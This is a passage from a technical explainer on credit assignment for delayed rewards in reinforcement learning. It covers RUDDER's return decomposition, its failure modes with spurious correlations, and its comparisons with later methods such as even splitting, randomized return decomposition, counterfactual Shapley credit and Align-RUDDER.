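$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_{t+1} \mid \text{steps } t-1 \text{ and } t\big] = \tilde{Q}_t - \tilde{Q}_{t-1}$$

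where $\tilde{Q}_t$ is the Q-value of the state and action at step $t$ under the original, delayed reward. The theorem assumes that the original reward arrives entirely at the end and that each payment depends only on the current and the previous step.

If each redistributed reward is the difference between consecutive Q-values, the rewards after step $t$ sum to the final Q-value minus the current one. The current Q-value is already the expected return, so this difference is zero in expectation. Conversely, if the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every step, the rewards so far must equal the expected return, so each new reward must be the change in it.

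The example satisfies this condition. After the start, the agent gains 3 with probability 0.4 and loses 2 with probability 0.6, which averages to zero. After taking the key, it gains or loses 5 with equal probability. An error-free predictor would always give an optimal redistribution, because its prediction at each step would be the Q-value.

**With an optimal redistribution, Q-values reduce to averages of the immediate reward.** In general, the Q-value under the new reward, $Q_t$, is the expected immediate reward $\bar{r}_t$ plus $\kappa_t$. If $\kappa_t$ is zero, only the immediate reward remains:

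$$Q_t = \bar{r}_t = \tilde{Q}_t - \psi^{\pi}(s_t)$$

The offset $\psi^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the average Q-value of the steps that lead to $s_t$. It depends on the state but not on the action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action has the highest Q-value. In the example, the original Q-values are 5 for taking the key and 0 for leaving it. After redistribution, they are 3 and −2, and the gap is still 5.

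Redistributing the reward reduces the number of episodes the agent needs to learn the value of taking the key. Under the original reward, taking the key leads to a return of 10 or 0 with equal probability, so the standard deviation is 5. An agent that averages returns would need 100 episodes with the key to get the standard error down to 0.5. The redistributed reward for taking the key is 3 every time, so one episode is enough.

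But the predictor still has to average over the same noisy episodes to learn that a key is worth 5. RUDDER therefore has an advantage only if the network can recognise patterns that many episodes share, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will.

The redistributed rewards are also specific to one policy. Once the agent always takes the key and opens the door, the correct predictions are 10, 10, 10 and 10, and the redistributed rewards are 10, 0, 0 and 0. The key is as necessary as before, but taking it receives no reward because the agent was certain to take it. Leaving it would now receive a reward of −10. A redistributed reward therefore measures how much a step changed the predicted return under the current policy, not how much the success depended on that step. These rewards can understate a necessary step when read as an explanation of the episode.

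RUDDER has to keep retraining the predictor as the policy improves, so the agent learns from a reward that keeps changing. Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that one can prove this double learning process converges under standard assumptions, but that proving it converges to an optimal policy is difficult.

### Rewards that depend on the previous step

Most reinforcement learning theory assumes that rewards are Markov, so the expected reward depends only on the current state and action. An optimal redistribution usually violates this assumption.

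Suppose the agent in the example can also reach the unlocked door through a tunnel that usually collapses. The predicted return is 1 in the tunnel and 5 in the ordinary corridor. Once the agent opens the door, the prediction is 10 either way. The redistributed reward for opening the door is therefore 9 after the tunnel and 5 after the corridor, although the state and the action are the same. Because this reward also depends on the previous step, it is "second-order Markov".

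To allow for this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues define a new kind of problem, the sequence-Markov decision process, in which state transitions are still Markov but rewards need not be. Temporal-difference learning is built on the Bellman equation, which expresses a Q-value in terms of the next step's Q-value. That equation no longer holds in general for these processes.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues offer several ways of learning that avoid or tolerate the problem. The simplest averages the immediate rewards, as the third theorem allows. If the redistribution isn't optimal, the agent can estimate $\kappa_t$ separately and add it back. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, can use the redistributed rewards in place of Q-values. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, is also possible, but in the January 2019 version they considered it less suitable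 for Atari games because the Q-values shift whenever the redistribution changes, even though the optimal policies don't.

### Explaining away

An accurate return predictor can still be useless for assigning credit. If the only reward arrives at the end and has to be Markov, the last state must contain everything that determines it, such as a running score or an open door. A network that receives the whole episode as input can then predict the return from the last state alone. The contributions of the four steps would be 0, 0, 0 and 10, so the redistributed reward would be as delayed as the original.

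Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". Later states account for the return, so the earlier actions that caused it get no credit. Every policy keeps its expected return, so the first theorem still holds. The attribution is also accurate about the predictor, which did rely on the last state, just as the heatmap accurately showed that the horse classifier relied on the tag. But an accurate attribution helps with credit assignment only if the predictor relies on the causes of the return.

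The remedy is to replace the states by differences. The network receives

$$\Delta_t = \Delta(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

which describes how a step differs from the one before. The key now shows up only at the moment the agent takes it. Later differences don't contain it, so the LSTM has to store it in memory in order to predict the return.

This works fully only if the differences are statistically independent of each other, as the derivation assumes, and they often won't be. An opening door implies that the agent took a key earlier, so a network could still base its prediction on the door and not use the key. Training the LSTM to predict the return at every step counteracts this. When the agent takes the key, the door hasn't opened yet, so the LSTM minimizes its error at that step by raising its prediction to 5.

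For Atari games, the difference was the pixel-by-pixel change between two consecutive frames. The researchers also included the current frame to keep motionless objects visible, but that frame may contain some of the information that the differences were supposed to remove, such as the displayed score.

### Three ways of dividing the prediction

In principle, any contribution method can divide the predicted return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider prediction differences, integrated gradients and LRP. They rule out sensitivity analysis, mainly because slopes don't measure contributions. Earlier researchers had used it to improve policies by passing slopes back through a model of the return.

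RUDDER prefers prediction differences to IG and LRP because those methods use the later part of the episode to score the earlier part. For example, let $k$ be 1 if the agent took the key and $d$ be 1 if it opened the door, and suppose the predictor computes $g = 10\,k\,d$ at the end. With a baseline of zero, IG gives 5 to the key and 5 to the door in a successful episode. If the agent took the key but left the door shut, both get 0.

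| | Payment for the key, door opened later | Payment for the key, door left shut | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction differences | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| IG | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With IG, the reward assigned to the key depends on something the agent hasn't done yet. This adds noise and leaves an expected future reward of 2.5 after the key, so the redistribution isn't optimal. It is worse for learning, although it is still complete and perhaps more natural as an explanation of a successful episode, because the key and the door were equally necessary.

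One weakness of prediction differences is that they turn any fluctuation in the predictions into reward. If the true value stays at 5 but the network predicts 5.4 and then 4.7, the agent receives a reward of −0.7 for a harmless step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues argue that an LSTM is less prone to this than a feedforward network, which must estimate the expected return from scratch at every step. An LSTM changes its memory mainly when something informative happens. Consecutive predictions also rely on much the same memory, so their errors tend to be similar and cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the other.

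The first version from 2018 has a different emphasis. There, Arjona-Medina and colleagues proposed LRP, Taylor decomposition or IG for going back through the LSTM, and added predictions at every step as an extra training task. By January 2019, prediction differences had taken over almost everywhere:

| Experiment | January 2019 version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Grid World | Prediction differences | Prediction differences |
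| The Choice | Prediction differences | Prediction differences |
| Trace-Back | Prediction differences | Prediction differences |
| Charge-Discharge | LRP | Not among the main tasks |
| Atari games | Prediction differences | Prediction differences |

The entry for Grid World in the published version is doubtful. In the appendix to a later preprint, Arjona-Medina and colleagues write that RUDDER used the optimal redistribution in this task, but in the main text they write that the LSTM's prediction differences supplied the redistribution in all three tasks. If the appendix is right, the Grid World results may show what a perfect predictor would achieve instead of what a trained one achieved.

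Neither 2019 version credits any of its main results to IG, and LRP accounts for only one small task. RUDDER's success therefore supports the idea of dividing a predicted return, but provides little evidence for the methods that produce heatmaps.

### Finding episodes worth learning from

A predictor can't learn about a reward that the agent has never received. The full algorithm therefore adds two components to the LSTM.

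The first is "safe exploration", in which the agent tries new actions for part of an episode but avoids those with low Q-values, which often lead to states where it gets stuck. This makes it more likely to survive until a delayed reward arrives.

The second is the "lessons replay buffer", a store of instructive episodes. If the LSTM's prediction for an episode is far off, the episode probably contains a reward that the network hasn't yet learned to predict. Such episodes go into the buffer, and training samples those with the largest errors most often.

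Recorded human play can fill the buffer too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expect RUDDER to reward a person's key actions even in episodes that went badly, because the mistakes that spoiled them would get negative payments. The second row of the key example shows how this would work. (Align-RUDDER, a later version, learns from a handful of demonstrations.)

### Three small tasks with long delays

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three artificial tasks to expose the weaknesses of the competing methods. All three are small enough for the agent to keep its Q-values in a table. RUDDER used a simplified LSTM for these tasks, without safe exploration or the lessons buffer.

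In **Grid World**, a bomb lies $d$ steps from the start on a 31 by 31 grid. An agent that visits the bomb has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode, after about $1.5d$ steps. Each step towards the bomb gives a small negative reward and each step away gives a small positive one, so the immediate rewards favour the wrong direction. RUDDER learned significantly faster at every delay than temporal-difference learning, Monte Carlo learning and Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many continuations.

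**The Choice** comes down to a single decision. The first action is "+" or "−", and everything afterwards is chance. At each later step, the agent lands in a "charged" state with probability $p$ or in a neutral one. If $n$ is the number of charged states it visits in $T$ steps, the return is

$$C\,(n - pT) + b \quad\text{for } + \qquad\text{and}\qquad -C\,(n - pT) \quad\text{for } -$$

The term with $C$ averages to zero, so the actions differ on average only by the bonus $b$. Monte Carlo learning has to detect this bonus despite the noise from that term. With $C = 1$, $p = 0.5$ and 100 steps, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 5.

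RUDDER's predictor can learn that each charged state shifts the return by a fixed amount, and RUDDER assigns each shift as reward when it happens. This leaves only the bonus to be credited to the first action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues illustrate this with a watchmaker who wants to know whether a certain brand is worth repairing. If bad weather makes some deliveries expensive, the watchmaker can learn to recognise those costs and subtract them, instead of averaging over years of weather.

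The table gives the mean number of episodes that each method needed to solve The Choice, over 100 trials, as Arjona-Medina and colleagues report them:

| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Temporal-difference learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 40 | 3,739 | 56,945 | 466,531 |
| 50 | 3,884 | 73,243 | – |
| 100 | 4,147 | 119,568 | – |
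| 500 | 5,769 | 345,533 | – |

RUDDER learns three times as fast as Monte Carlo learning at a delay of 10 and sixty times as fast at a delay of 500. RUDDER's learning time barely grows as the delay increases.

The numbers don't support the stronger claim that RUDDER's advantage grows exponentially with the delay. When the delay increases 50-fold, from 10 to 500, the time for Monte Carlo increases only 32-fold. We would expect roughly proportional growth, because the variance of the noise is proportional to the number of steps. The time for temporal-difference learning grows by a factor of 2.6 when the delay doubles from 10 to 20, and by 2.7 when it doubles again to 40. With exponential growth, the second factor would be much larger than the first.

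The claim rests partly on a theorem about how slowly a reward spreads backwards. If all estimates start at zero and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the first update to reach a step $i$ places before the end is only $\eta^{i+1}$ times the reward. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $i = 10$, this is a hundred-billionth of the reward. But later updates are far larger. If the agent repeats the same route, the estimate after $n$ episodes equals the reward times the probability of getting at least $i + 1$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\eta$. The estimate reaches half its final value after about $(i+1)/\eta$ episodes, which for $\eta = 0.1$ is 110 when $i = 10$ and 210 when $i = 20$. The learning time on a fixed route therefore grows only linearly with the delay, even though the first update shrinks exponentially.

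**Trace-Back** is a task used to compare RUDDER with reward shaping, an older technique that adds extra rewards without changing the optimal policies. The extra reward is the change in a "potential" that somebody assigns to each state. The agent moves on a 15 by 15 grid for 20 steps, but only its first two moves affect the reward. Going up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while anything else gives 50 immediately and nothing later.

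The reward shaping methods had an advantage in this comparison because their potentials came from RUDDER's own LSTM, but they all still learned significantly more slowly than RUDDER. According to Arjona-Medina and colleagues, this is because shaping keeps the original reward at the end of the episode, so the agent still has to learn about a delayed reward. RUDDER was the fastest method tested, but it may not be the fastest available, because they left out Monte Carlo learning, which they say solves this task very fast.

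**Charge-Discharge**, the task on which RUDDER used LRP, appears in the January 2019 version. Discharging a charged battery earns a reward of 10, discharging an empty one earns 1, and charging earns nothing. The total reward is given only at the end. The best policy alternates between charging and discharging. RUDDER again learned significantly faster than temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning. LRP can therefore work for credit assignment in a simple case, but it was not compared with prediction differences on the same task.

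### Atari games

For a harder test, Arjona-Medina and colleagues added RUDDER to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone on 52 Atari games. Each agent trained for 200 million frames, with three random seeds per game.

The comparison was fair in several ways. Plain PPO also used the safe exploration strategy, and both versions had the same settings, which the researchers had tuned for plain PPO. PPO normally keeps only the sign of a reward, so a large delayed reward counts no more than a small immediate one. The researchers instead scaled rewards by the largest seen so far.

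RUDDER learned faster in 32 games and plain PPO in 20. RUDDER finished training with the higher score in 29 games and plain PPO in 23. These differences are small. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 29 to 23 about half the time, and one at least as uneven as 32 to 20 about one time in eight.

The gains were much larger in four games that Arjona-Medina and colleagues selected for their delayed rewards:

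| Game | PPO with RUDDER | PPO alone | Delay in frames | Delayed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bowling* | 192 | 56 | 200 | Striking the pins |
| *Solaris* | 1,827 | 616 | 122 | Navigating the map |
| *Venture* | 1,350 | 820 | 150 | Finding treasure |
| *Seaquest* | 4,770 | 1,616 | 272 | Collecting divers |

In the January 2019 version, which used half as much training, RUDDER had a higher average score during training than plain PPO in 34 games and a lower one in 18. RUDDER's score was at least double plain PPO's in 11 games, while the reverse was true in none. The two sets of results suggest that RUDDER makes little difference in a typical game but a large difference in a minority of games.

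It is less certain that delayed rewards define this minority, because the list of delayed-reward games changed. The January 2019 list was *Bowling*, *Frostbite*, *PrivateEye* and *Venture*, and only two of these are on the published list. For the published list, the researchers chose games in which extensive exploration matters less, which might explain why *PrivateEye* is missing. A stronger test would have measured the delay in all 52 games and checked whether longer delays went with larger gains.

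*Venture* also shows how much RUDDER's lead depends on the comparison. In January 2019, RUDDER's best score was 910, about ten times plain PPO's 90. In the published version, the final scores differ by a factor of only 1.6, but plain PPO had twice as long to learn and also used the safe exploration strategy. Either change could explain much of the narrowing, in which case part of RUDDER's earlier lead did not come from redistributing the reward.

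In a chart of one *Bowling* episode, the original reward arrives only at the end of 200 frames, while the redistributed reward is concentrated on the moments when the agent steers the ball towards the pins. This looks right, and the redistributed rewards at least passed a practical test that isn't applied to heatmaps, since the agent that learned from them scored more than three times as high. But one well-chosen episode doesn't show how often the redistribution was this sensible.

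Arjona-Medina and colleagues don't recommend RUDDER for every task. Training the LSTM takes extra time, which is wasted if rewards aren't delayed, and the network has difficulty with extremely long sequences. They had to cut the Atari episodes into 500-frame pieces. They also warn that the redistribution can introduce spurious rewards. Later comparisons with other methods tested how much harm a faulty predictor does.

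## What happens when the credit is wrong

A return predictor learns from past episodes, which can contain spurious correlations just as a photo dataset can. In the key-and-door example, lighting the lamp had no effect on the return and the predictor ignored it. Suppose instead that the agents in the training episodes lit the lamp almost every time they had the key and almost never without it. If the key covers only a few pixels while the lamp brightens the whole room, the predictor may rely on the lamp to tell whether the agent has the key. It still predicts the return well, but its prediction changes one step late, when the agent lights the lamp instead of when it gets the key.

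### The lamp that stands in for the key

In a successful episode the predictions are now 2, 2, 5 and 10 instead of 2, 5, 5 and 10, so the payment of 3 goes to the lamp instead of the key. These are the payments in other episodes:

| Episode | Start | Key step | Lamp step | Door step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, lights lamp, opens door | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Takes key, lights lamp, leaves door shut | 2 | 0 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
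| Takes key, leaves lamp dark, opens door | 2 | 0 | −2 | 10 | 10 |
| Leaves key, lights lamp | 2 | 0 | 3 | −5 | 0 |
| Leaves key, leaves lamp dark | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

When the agent lights the lamp without having the key, the prediction rises from 2 to 5 and then drops to 0 because the door stays shut. The credits are 2, 0, 3 and −5, which add up to the true return of 0.

A learner that sums the new rewards from each action to the end of the episode is not misled. If the agent takes the key and lights the lamp, the new rewards add up to 8 or −2, depending on the door, and average 3. If it leaves the key, they add up to −2 whatever it does with the lamp. The difference of 5 is the same as under the original reward. For an agent that has the key, the new rewards from the lamp step onwards average 3 whether or not it lights the lamp, so this learner correctly treats the lamp as irrelevant.

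A learner that uses only the immediate reward gets 0 whether it takes the key or leaves it, but 3 for lighting the lamp and −2 for leaving it dark. It learns to light the lamp but never learns to prefer taking the key.

The summing learner is safe with any predictor $g$, however bad, because the intermediate predictions cancel. Counting the correction at the end of the episode, the payments from step $t$ onwards add up to

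$$\text{return} - g(\text{steps } 0 \text{ to } t-1)$$

The prediction was fixed before the agent chose its action at step $t$, so subtracting it lowers the value of every action equally. This argument fails for attribution methods in which later actions can change the credit given to earlier steps. In a successful episode, integrated gradients gave the key and the door a credit of 5 each. A learner that sums credit from the door step onwards then counts only 5 for opening the door, although opening it raises the return by 10.

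### What return equivalence protects

Return equivalence preserves the ranking of policies by expected total reward, but learners that use only part of that total can still go wrong. This affects the variant that estimates Q-values from immediate rewards alone, and policy gradients that use a single reward in place of a Q-value. Both rely on later rewards averaging zero. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore claim too much for these two methods when they write that their learning algorithms remain valid under a non-optimal redistribution because the best policies stay the same. In the lamp example, later rewards average 3 after taking the key and −2 after leaving it. Estimating these averages and adding them back would restore the correct gap between the two actions.

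In the small artificial tasks, RUDDER's main method kept a running average of the immediate rewards, so it needed them to be redistributed well. In the Atari games, PPO also learned to estimate the value of later rewards, which makes it less vulnerable to misplaced credit.

Return equivalence doesn't guarantee faster learning either. After the agent has taken the key and lit the lamp, the summing learner's total is 8 or −2, with a standard deviation of 5. That is as noisy as the original reward, so the agent doesn't learn in fewer episodes, as it would with a correct redistribution. A predictor that fluctuates for no reason can even make learning slower than it was without redistribution, because subtracting its predictions adds noise.

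Unlike a classifier, an agent that learns from wrong credit changes its own future data, which can correct the error. The horse photographs stayed the same however much the classifier relied on the source tag. But once the agent lights the lamp in every episode, the lamp no longer indicates whether the agent takes the key. If it still takes the key 40% of the time, the average return after lighting the lamp is 2, and a retrained predictor would give the lamp no credit. This correction works only if new episodes replace the old ones in the predictor's training data, and by then the agent has spent time learning a useless habit.

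### Splitting the return evenly

If a predictor can assign credit to the wrong step, it is worth asking how much an agent gains from a careful division in the first place. Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, avoid attribution altogether. They divide each episode's return evenly among its steps and then average over past episodes. Up to a constant factor, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

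$$\hat{r}(s, a) = \text{average return of the past episodes that contain } (s, a)$$

This requires no return predictor. In a small environment, the agent keeps a list of returns for each state-action pair. In a large one, it stores each step with the return of its episode, and the network that estimates Q-values averages the returns.

Splitting returns evenly gives lighting the lamp about as much credit as taking the key, because the average return for steps with either action is about 5 in the training episodes above. Any action that often accompanies success gets credit for it. The method also loses return equivalence, because the averaged rewards in an episode needn't add up to its return. Gangwani and colleagues argue informally that the rewards still push the agent towards better policies because they correlate with the return, but leave a proof of convergence to future work.

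The method nevertheless worked very well in experiments on locomotion tasks, where simulated robots learn to move in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The robot normally receives a reward at every step, but the researchers withheld these rewards and gave the whole sum at the end of the episode. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns both a policy and its Q-values, then learned nothing useful. With even splitting, it learned faster than every alternative on every task, over five random seeds.

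One of the alternatives was the method from *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Like RUDDER, it trains a network, in this case a transformer, to predict the return and break it up into steps. Its results came from that paper's earlier runs, which didn't cover three of the tasks. The comparison therefore suggests that splitting the return evenly can beat a learned division, but it provides little evidence about RUDDER itself.

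Splitting credit evenly also has an accidental advantage on some of these tasks. Gangwani and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so no step can earn a negative reward and an agent can collect more by making the episode last longer. That incentive helps a robot whose episode ends when it falls over, but it would hurt an agent that ought to finish quickly.

### Randomized return decomposition

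*Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method between even splitting and a full division of the return. It trains a network to give every step a reward $\hat{r}_t$ so that the rewards add up to the episode's return. Because the model is a plain sum, each step's share is its $\hat{r}_t$, and no separate attribution method is needed.

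But the returns alone provide little information about the shares. If a two-step episode has a return of 10, the shares (5, 5), (10, 0) and (1,000, −990) fit it equally well. Other episodes narrow the choice, but an episode of 1,000 steps still provides only one return. Ren and colleagues point out that some solutions fit the returns but are nearly useless for guiding an agent.

Their method, randomized return decomposition, estimates the sum from $K$ randomly chosen steps. The network's rewards for those steps, multiplied by $T/K$ for an episode of $T$ steps, have to match the return. This saves computation, and Ren and colleagues prove that it also changes what the network learns. Averaged over the random choices, the error for one episode is

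$$\Big(\text{return} - \sum_t \hat{r}_t\Big)^2 + T^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{r}_t)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1 - \frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)$$

The second term penalises differences between the shares, so in the two-step example it favours (5, 5). The penalty has its full weight at $K = 1$, where the best solution is to split the return evenly if all episodes have the same length. At $K = T$ the penalty vanishes, leaving only the fit to the return. Ren and colleagues use $K = 64$ for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, which reduces the penalty's weight to about 1.5% of its maximum.

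The researchers repeated the MuJoCo comparison with 30 runs per method and included RUDDER. Randomized return decomposition generally learned faster than RUDDER and reached better policies, and it usually ended with better policies than even splitting did. Removing the penalty that pulls credit towards even shares lowered performance in most environments.

Credit assignment only partly accounts for RUDDER performing worse than Ren and colleagues' method. They explain that RUDDER's predictor needs episodes from the current policy, while their method can keep learning from old ones. An algorithm that reuses its data would probably learn faster even if both methods divided every return equally well.

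It is also unclear how much the division itself contributed. Increasing $K$ brought only marginal gains in most environments. The clear exception was HalfCheetah, a running task whose episodes can't end early and are therefore the longest. This fits the suspicion that even splitting succeeds partly because it rewards survival, although longer episodes might make a finer division more useful anyway.

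These MuJoCo tasks also suit even splitting unusually well, because the delayed reward is a sum of small rewards that the robot earned along the way, so nearly every step contributed. In the key-and-door example, only two actions determine the reward. A sum of per-step rewards could fit those episodes perfectly by assigning 10 to opening the door and 0 to everything else, which would leave the reward as delayed as before. The penalty would then move some of the 10 to other steps that successful episodes have in common, such as taking the key and lighting the lamp.

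Gangwani and colleagues also report one result on a task with sparser rewards. A team of rovers had to gather at points of interest, and a point counted only when the required number of rovers, one to four depending on the version, were there at once. Splitting the return evenly again helped the team learn faster and score higher than with the original rewards. This shows that even splitting can work outside locomotion, but the experiment didn't include a learned division of the return.

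### Credit from attention weights

*Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Ferret, Marinier and colleagues, presents SECRET, a method that computes credit from the attention weights of a transformer trained to predict the sign of the reward from the steps of an episode. The credit for each earlier step is its attention weight multiplied by the reward. Ferret and colleagues want to transfer this credit to new tasks rather than fit the returns of a single task. According to *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), SECRET adds the credit to the new task through reward shaping, so the best policies stay the same.

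Credits based on attention weights can add up to the reward, because the weights sum to 1, but they don't measure how much each step contributed. Suppose a transformer gives two steps weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 0 and 10. The output is $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$, which comes entirely from the second step. If the reward is 10, attention-based credit would give 9 to the first step, which contributed nothing. When the credits are used for shaping, these errors only slow learning.

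*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that almost all such methods train an additional predictive model, which makes the whole system considerably more complex. Splitting the reward evenly works on the locomotion tasks, which supports this objection. The objection is weaker for tasks like The Choice, where only one action matters. An even split gives that action the same reward as each of the hundreds of irrelevant steps, and only averaging over many episodes can distinguish them.

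### Separating causes from companions

The lamp receives credit because it accompanies success. If every agent with the key lights the lamp and the predictor's input omits the key, no amount of data will reveal the mistake. To detect it, an algorithm needs more complete observations of the state, outside knowledge, or episodes in which an agent has the key or lights the lamp, but not both.

Generative return decomposition (Zhang et al., 2023) looks for the causal structure behind the rewards. *Latent Reward* (2024) describes it as focusing on the elements of the state related to the reward. In the example, it would have to keep the key and the door and discard the lamp. *Latent Reward* instead uses a large language model, which can draw on outside knowledge of the task to discard irrelevant information. That knowledge presumably includes the fact that keys open doors and lamps don't, but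 it would help less in an unfamiliar game with arbitrary rules.

Counterfactual contribution analysis, by Meulemans and colleagues (2023), compares how likely a reward was with and without knowledge of the action. Its credit for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{P(\text{reward} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{reward} \mid s)} - 1$$

At the start of the example, the agent has a 20% chance of the reward. Taking the key raises this to 50%, so the credit for taking it is $0.5/0.2 - 1 = 1.5$. Leaving the key lowers the chance to 0, so the credit for leaving it is $0/0.2 - 1 = -1$. Multiplying these credits by the reward of 10 and its initial probability of 0.2 gives 3 and −2, the same rewards an error-free RUDDER would assign. Once the agent has the key, its chance of the reward is 50% whether or not it lights the lamp, so the lamp's credit is 0.

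This works because the formula compares actions within the same state, and the state includes the fact that the agent has the key. But a network has to learn the probabilities, and the method doesn't ensure that the network will represent the state correctly. If its input doesn't include the key, the lamp will again appear to raise the chance of the reward.

### Replaying the episode with other actions

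*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) replaces the predictor's estimate with an experiment. The method replays a finished episode in a simulator, drawing new actions at some steps from a baseline policy, which during training is the agent's own policy. As long as the replay matches the original episode, the simulator reuses the original chance events. The difference between the original and replayed returns measures what the replaced actions contributed together, and the Shapley value divides it among them.

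Leave the lamp out of the example for a moment and take a successful episode:

- If the replay redraws only the key step, the agent takes the key again with 40% probability and otherwise fails. The average return falls from 10 to 4, a difference of 6.
- If it redraws only the door step, the average return is 5, a difference of 5.
- If it redraws both, the average return is 2, a difference of 8.

Replacing the key first gives it 6, and replacing it after the door gives it $8 - 5 = 3$, so its Shapley value is 4.5. The door gets the remaining 3.5. The same calculation for the other episodes gives:

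| Episode | Key step | Door step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes key, opens door | 4.5 | 3.5 | 8 |
| Takes key, leaves door shut | 1.5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Leaves key | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Each sum is the return minus 2, the average return of the agent's own policy. Li and colleagues prove that this redistribution preserves the best policies. The credit for taking the key averages 3, whereas RUDDER with a perfect predictor would assign 3 every time, so replays are noisier in this case. They are more attractive when the predictor is unreliable.

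The method's main assumption is that chance events, including the agent's random choices, are independent from one state to another. In the lamp example, this assumption leads to errors in credit. If the replay leaves the lamp dark, the state no longer matches the original, so the simulator also draws a new door action. The agent may now leave the door shut, and the lamp then gets some credit for a success it didn't affect. In failed episodes, it gets a similar amount of blame. These errors average to zero, but they add noise.

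Li and colleagues tested the method by using its credits in PPO. In their SkillLuck task, the first action leads either to a branch where the last of many actions decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Without added noise, several earlier credit-assignment methods did at least as well as the new one. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method succeeded more often than all of them, including RUDDER. Its one replay per episode doubled the number of simulated steps, but it needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

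The Combinatorial Lock was harder. The agent had to choose the right action up to 25 times in a row for a reward of 1, while a shortcut at every step offered a smaller immediate reward. Each run began with one successful episode in memory, so the test measured learning from a success instead of finding one. Only the new method scaled beyond 10 steps, and every earlier method collapsed by 15. The new method worked only when the agent practised most often on the parts of episodes with the largest credits. Otherwise, the failures outweighed the one success. With 16 replays per episode, the method needed fewer episodes than its competitors but not fewer simulated steps.

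A test on a small key-and-door grid called DoorKey shows how strongly credit depends on the baseline policy. The shortest successful route takes 13 steps. When the baseline was random actions, nearly all of these steps got similar credit, because one wrong step spoils the route. When the baseline was a policy that can already walk to the goal, the steps after the door got almost no credit. Picking up the key earned about as much as opening the door under both baselines. Splitting credit evenly is therefore close to the causal answer for this episode under the random baseline, but not under the other one.

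Li and colleagues judge that RUDDER satisfies completeness but credits actions that caused nothing, while their own method meets all their criteria. The criteria come from earlier work by two of the three researchers, and a method designed to meet them has an obvious advantage. Their objection to RUDDER is still reasonable, since a return predictor responds to good luck as well as good decisions.

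The new method also uses information that the others don't, because it can return to an earlier moment and try something else. A program can do this in a grid world, but a robot or a hospital can't restore the exact state in which it made a decision. Even where a simulator exists, random replacements rarely preserve a long chain of necessary actions, so the estimates become noisier as the chain grows. Li and colleagues leave to future work tests on Atari games and MuJoCo, where RUDDER and even splitting worked well.

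## Align-RUDDER: learning to mine a diamond from ten demonstrations

To mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, a player must first obtain a long series of materials and tools. An agent that tries actions at random will practically never mine one, so RUDDER has no successful episodes to learn from. People can record successful episodes, but this takes time, so there may be only a handful.

*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) adapts RUDDER to this situation. RUDDER's LSTM needs many examples, including failures to compare with the successes. If the failures come from random play, the LSTM trains only on excellent and terrible episodes and generalises badly to anything in between. *Align-RUDDER* replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which uses only successes and can work with two of them.

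### Lining up episodes like proteins

Biologists compare a protein across species by writing each version as a string of letters and lining up the strings, leaving gaps where one species has letters that the others lack. The stretches that stay the same are often the ones the protein needs to work. Patil and colleagues similarly assume that events shared by successful players matter for success. They write the events as amino-acid letters so that ClustalW, a standard program for aligning proteins, can process them.

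The first step is to define the events by clustering similar changes between consecutive states. Each cluster becomes one type of event. There should be no more than about 20 types, because with more, two demonstrations have so few events in common that a good alignment is hard to tell from a random one.

Suppose two players each earn a treasure worth 10. Player A's events are walk, key, walk, door, and player B's are walk, walk, key, door. Half of the events are walks, a quarter are keys and a quarter are doors.

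The second step sets a score for matching event $i$ with event $j$:

$$s_{ii} = \frac{1}{p_i}, \qquad s_{ij} = \alpha \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of event $i$ among all events, and $\alpha$ is usually a small negative number. Matching two walks scores 2, while matching two keys or two doors scores 4. (The appendix derives a logarithmic score instead, which favours rare events less steeply.)

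The third step finds the alignment with the highest total score, with no penalty for gaps. In the example, there are two ways to match three pairs of events. Matching both walks and the door scores 8, while matching one walk, the key and the door scores 10 because the key is rarer than a walk.

The fourth step turns the alignment into a position-specific scoring table. If $q_{i,t}$ is the share of demonstrations with event $i$ in column $t$, the score is

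$$s_{i,t} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{q_{i,t}}{p_i}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale. With $\lambda = \ln 2$, the example gives round numbers:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | walk | – | key | walk | door |
| Player B | walk | walk | key | – | door |
| Score for that event | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

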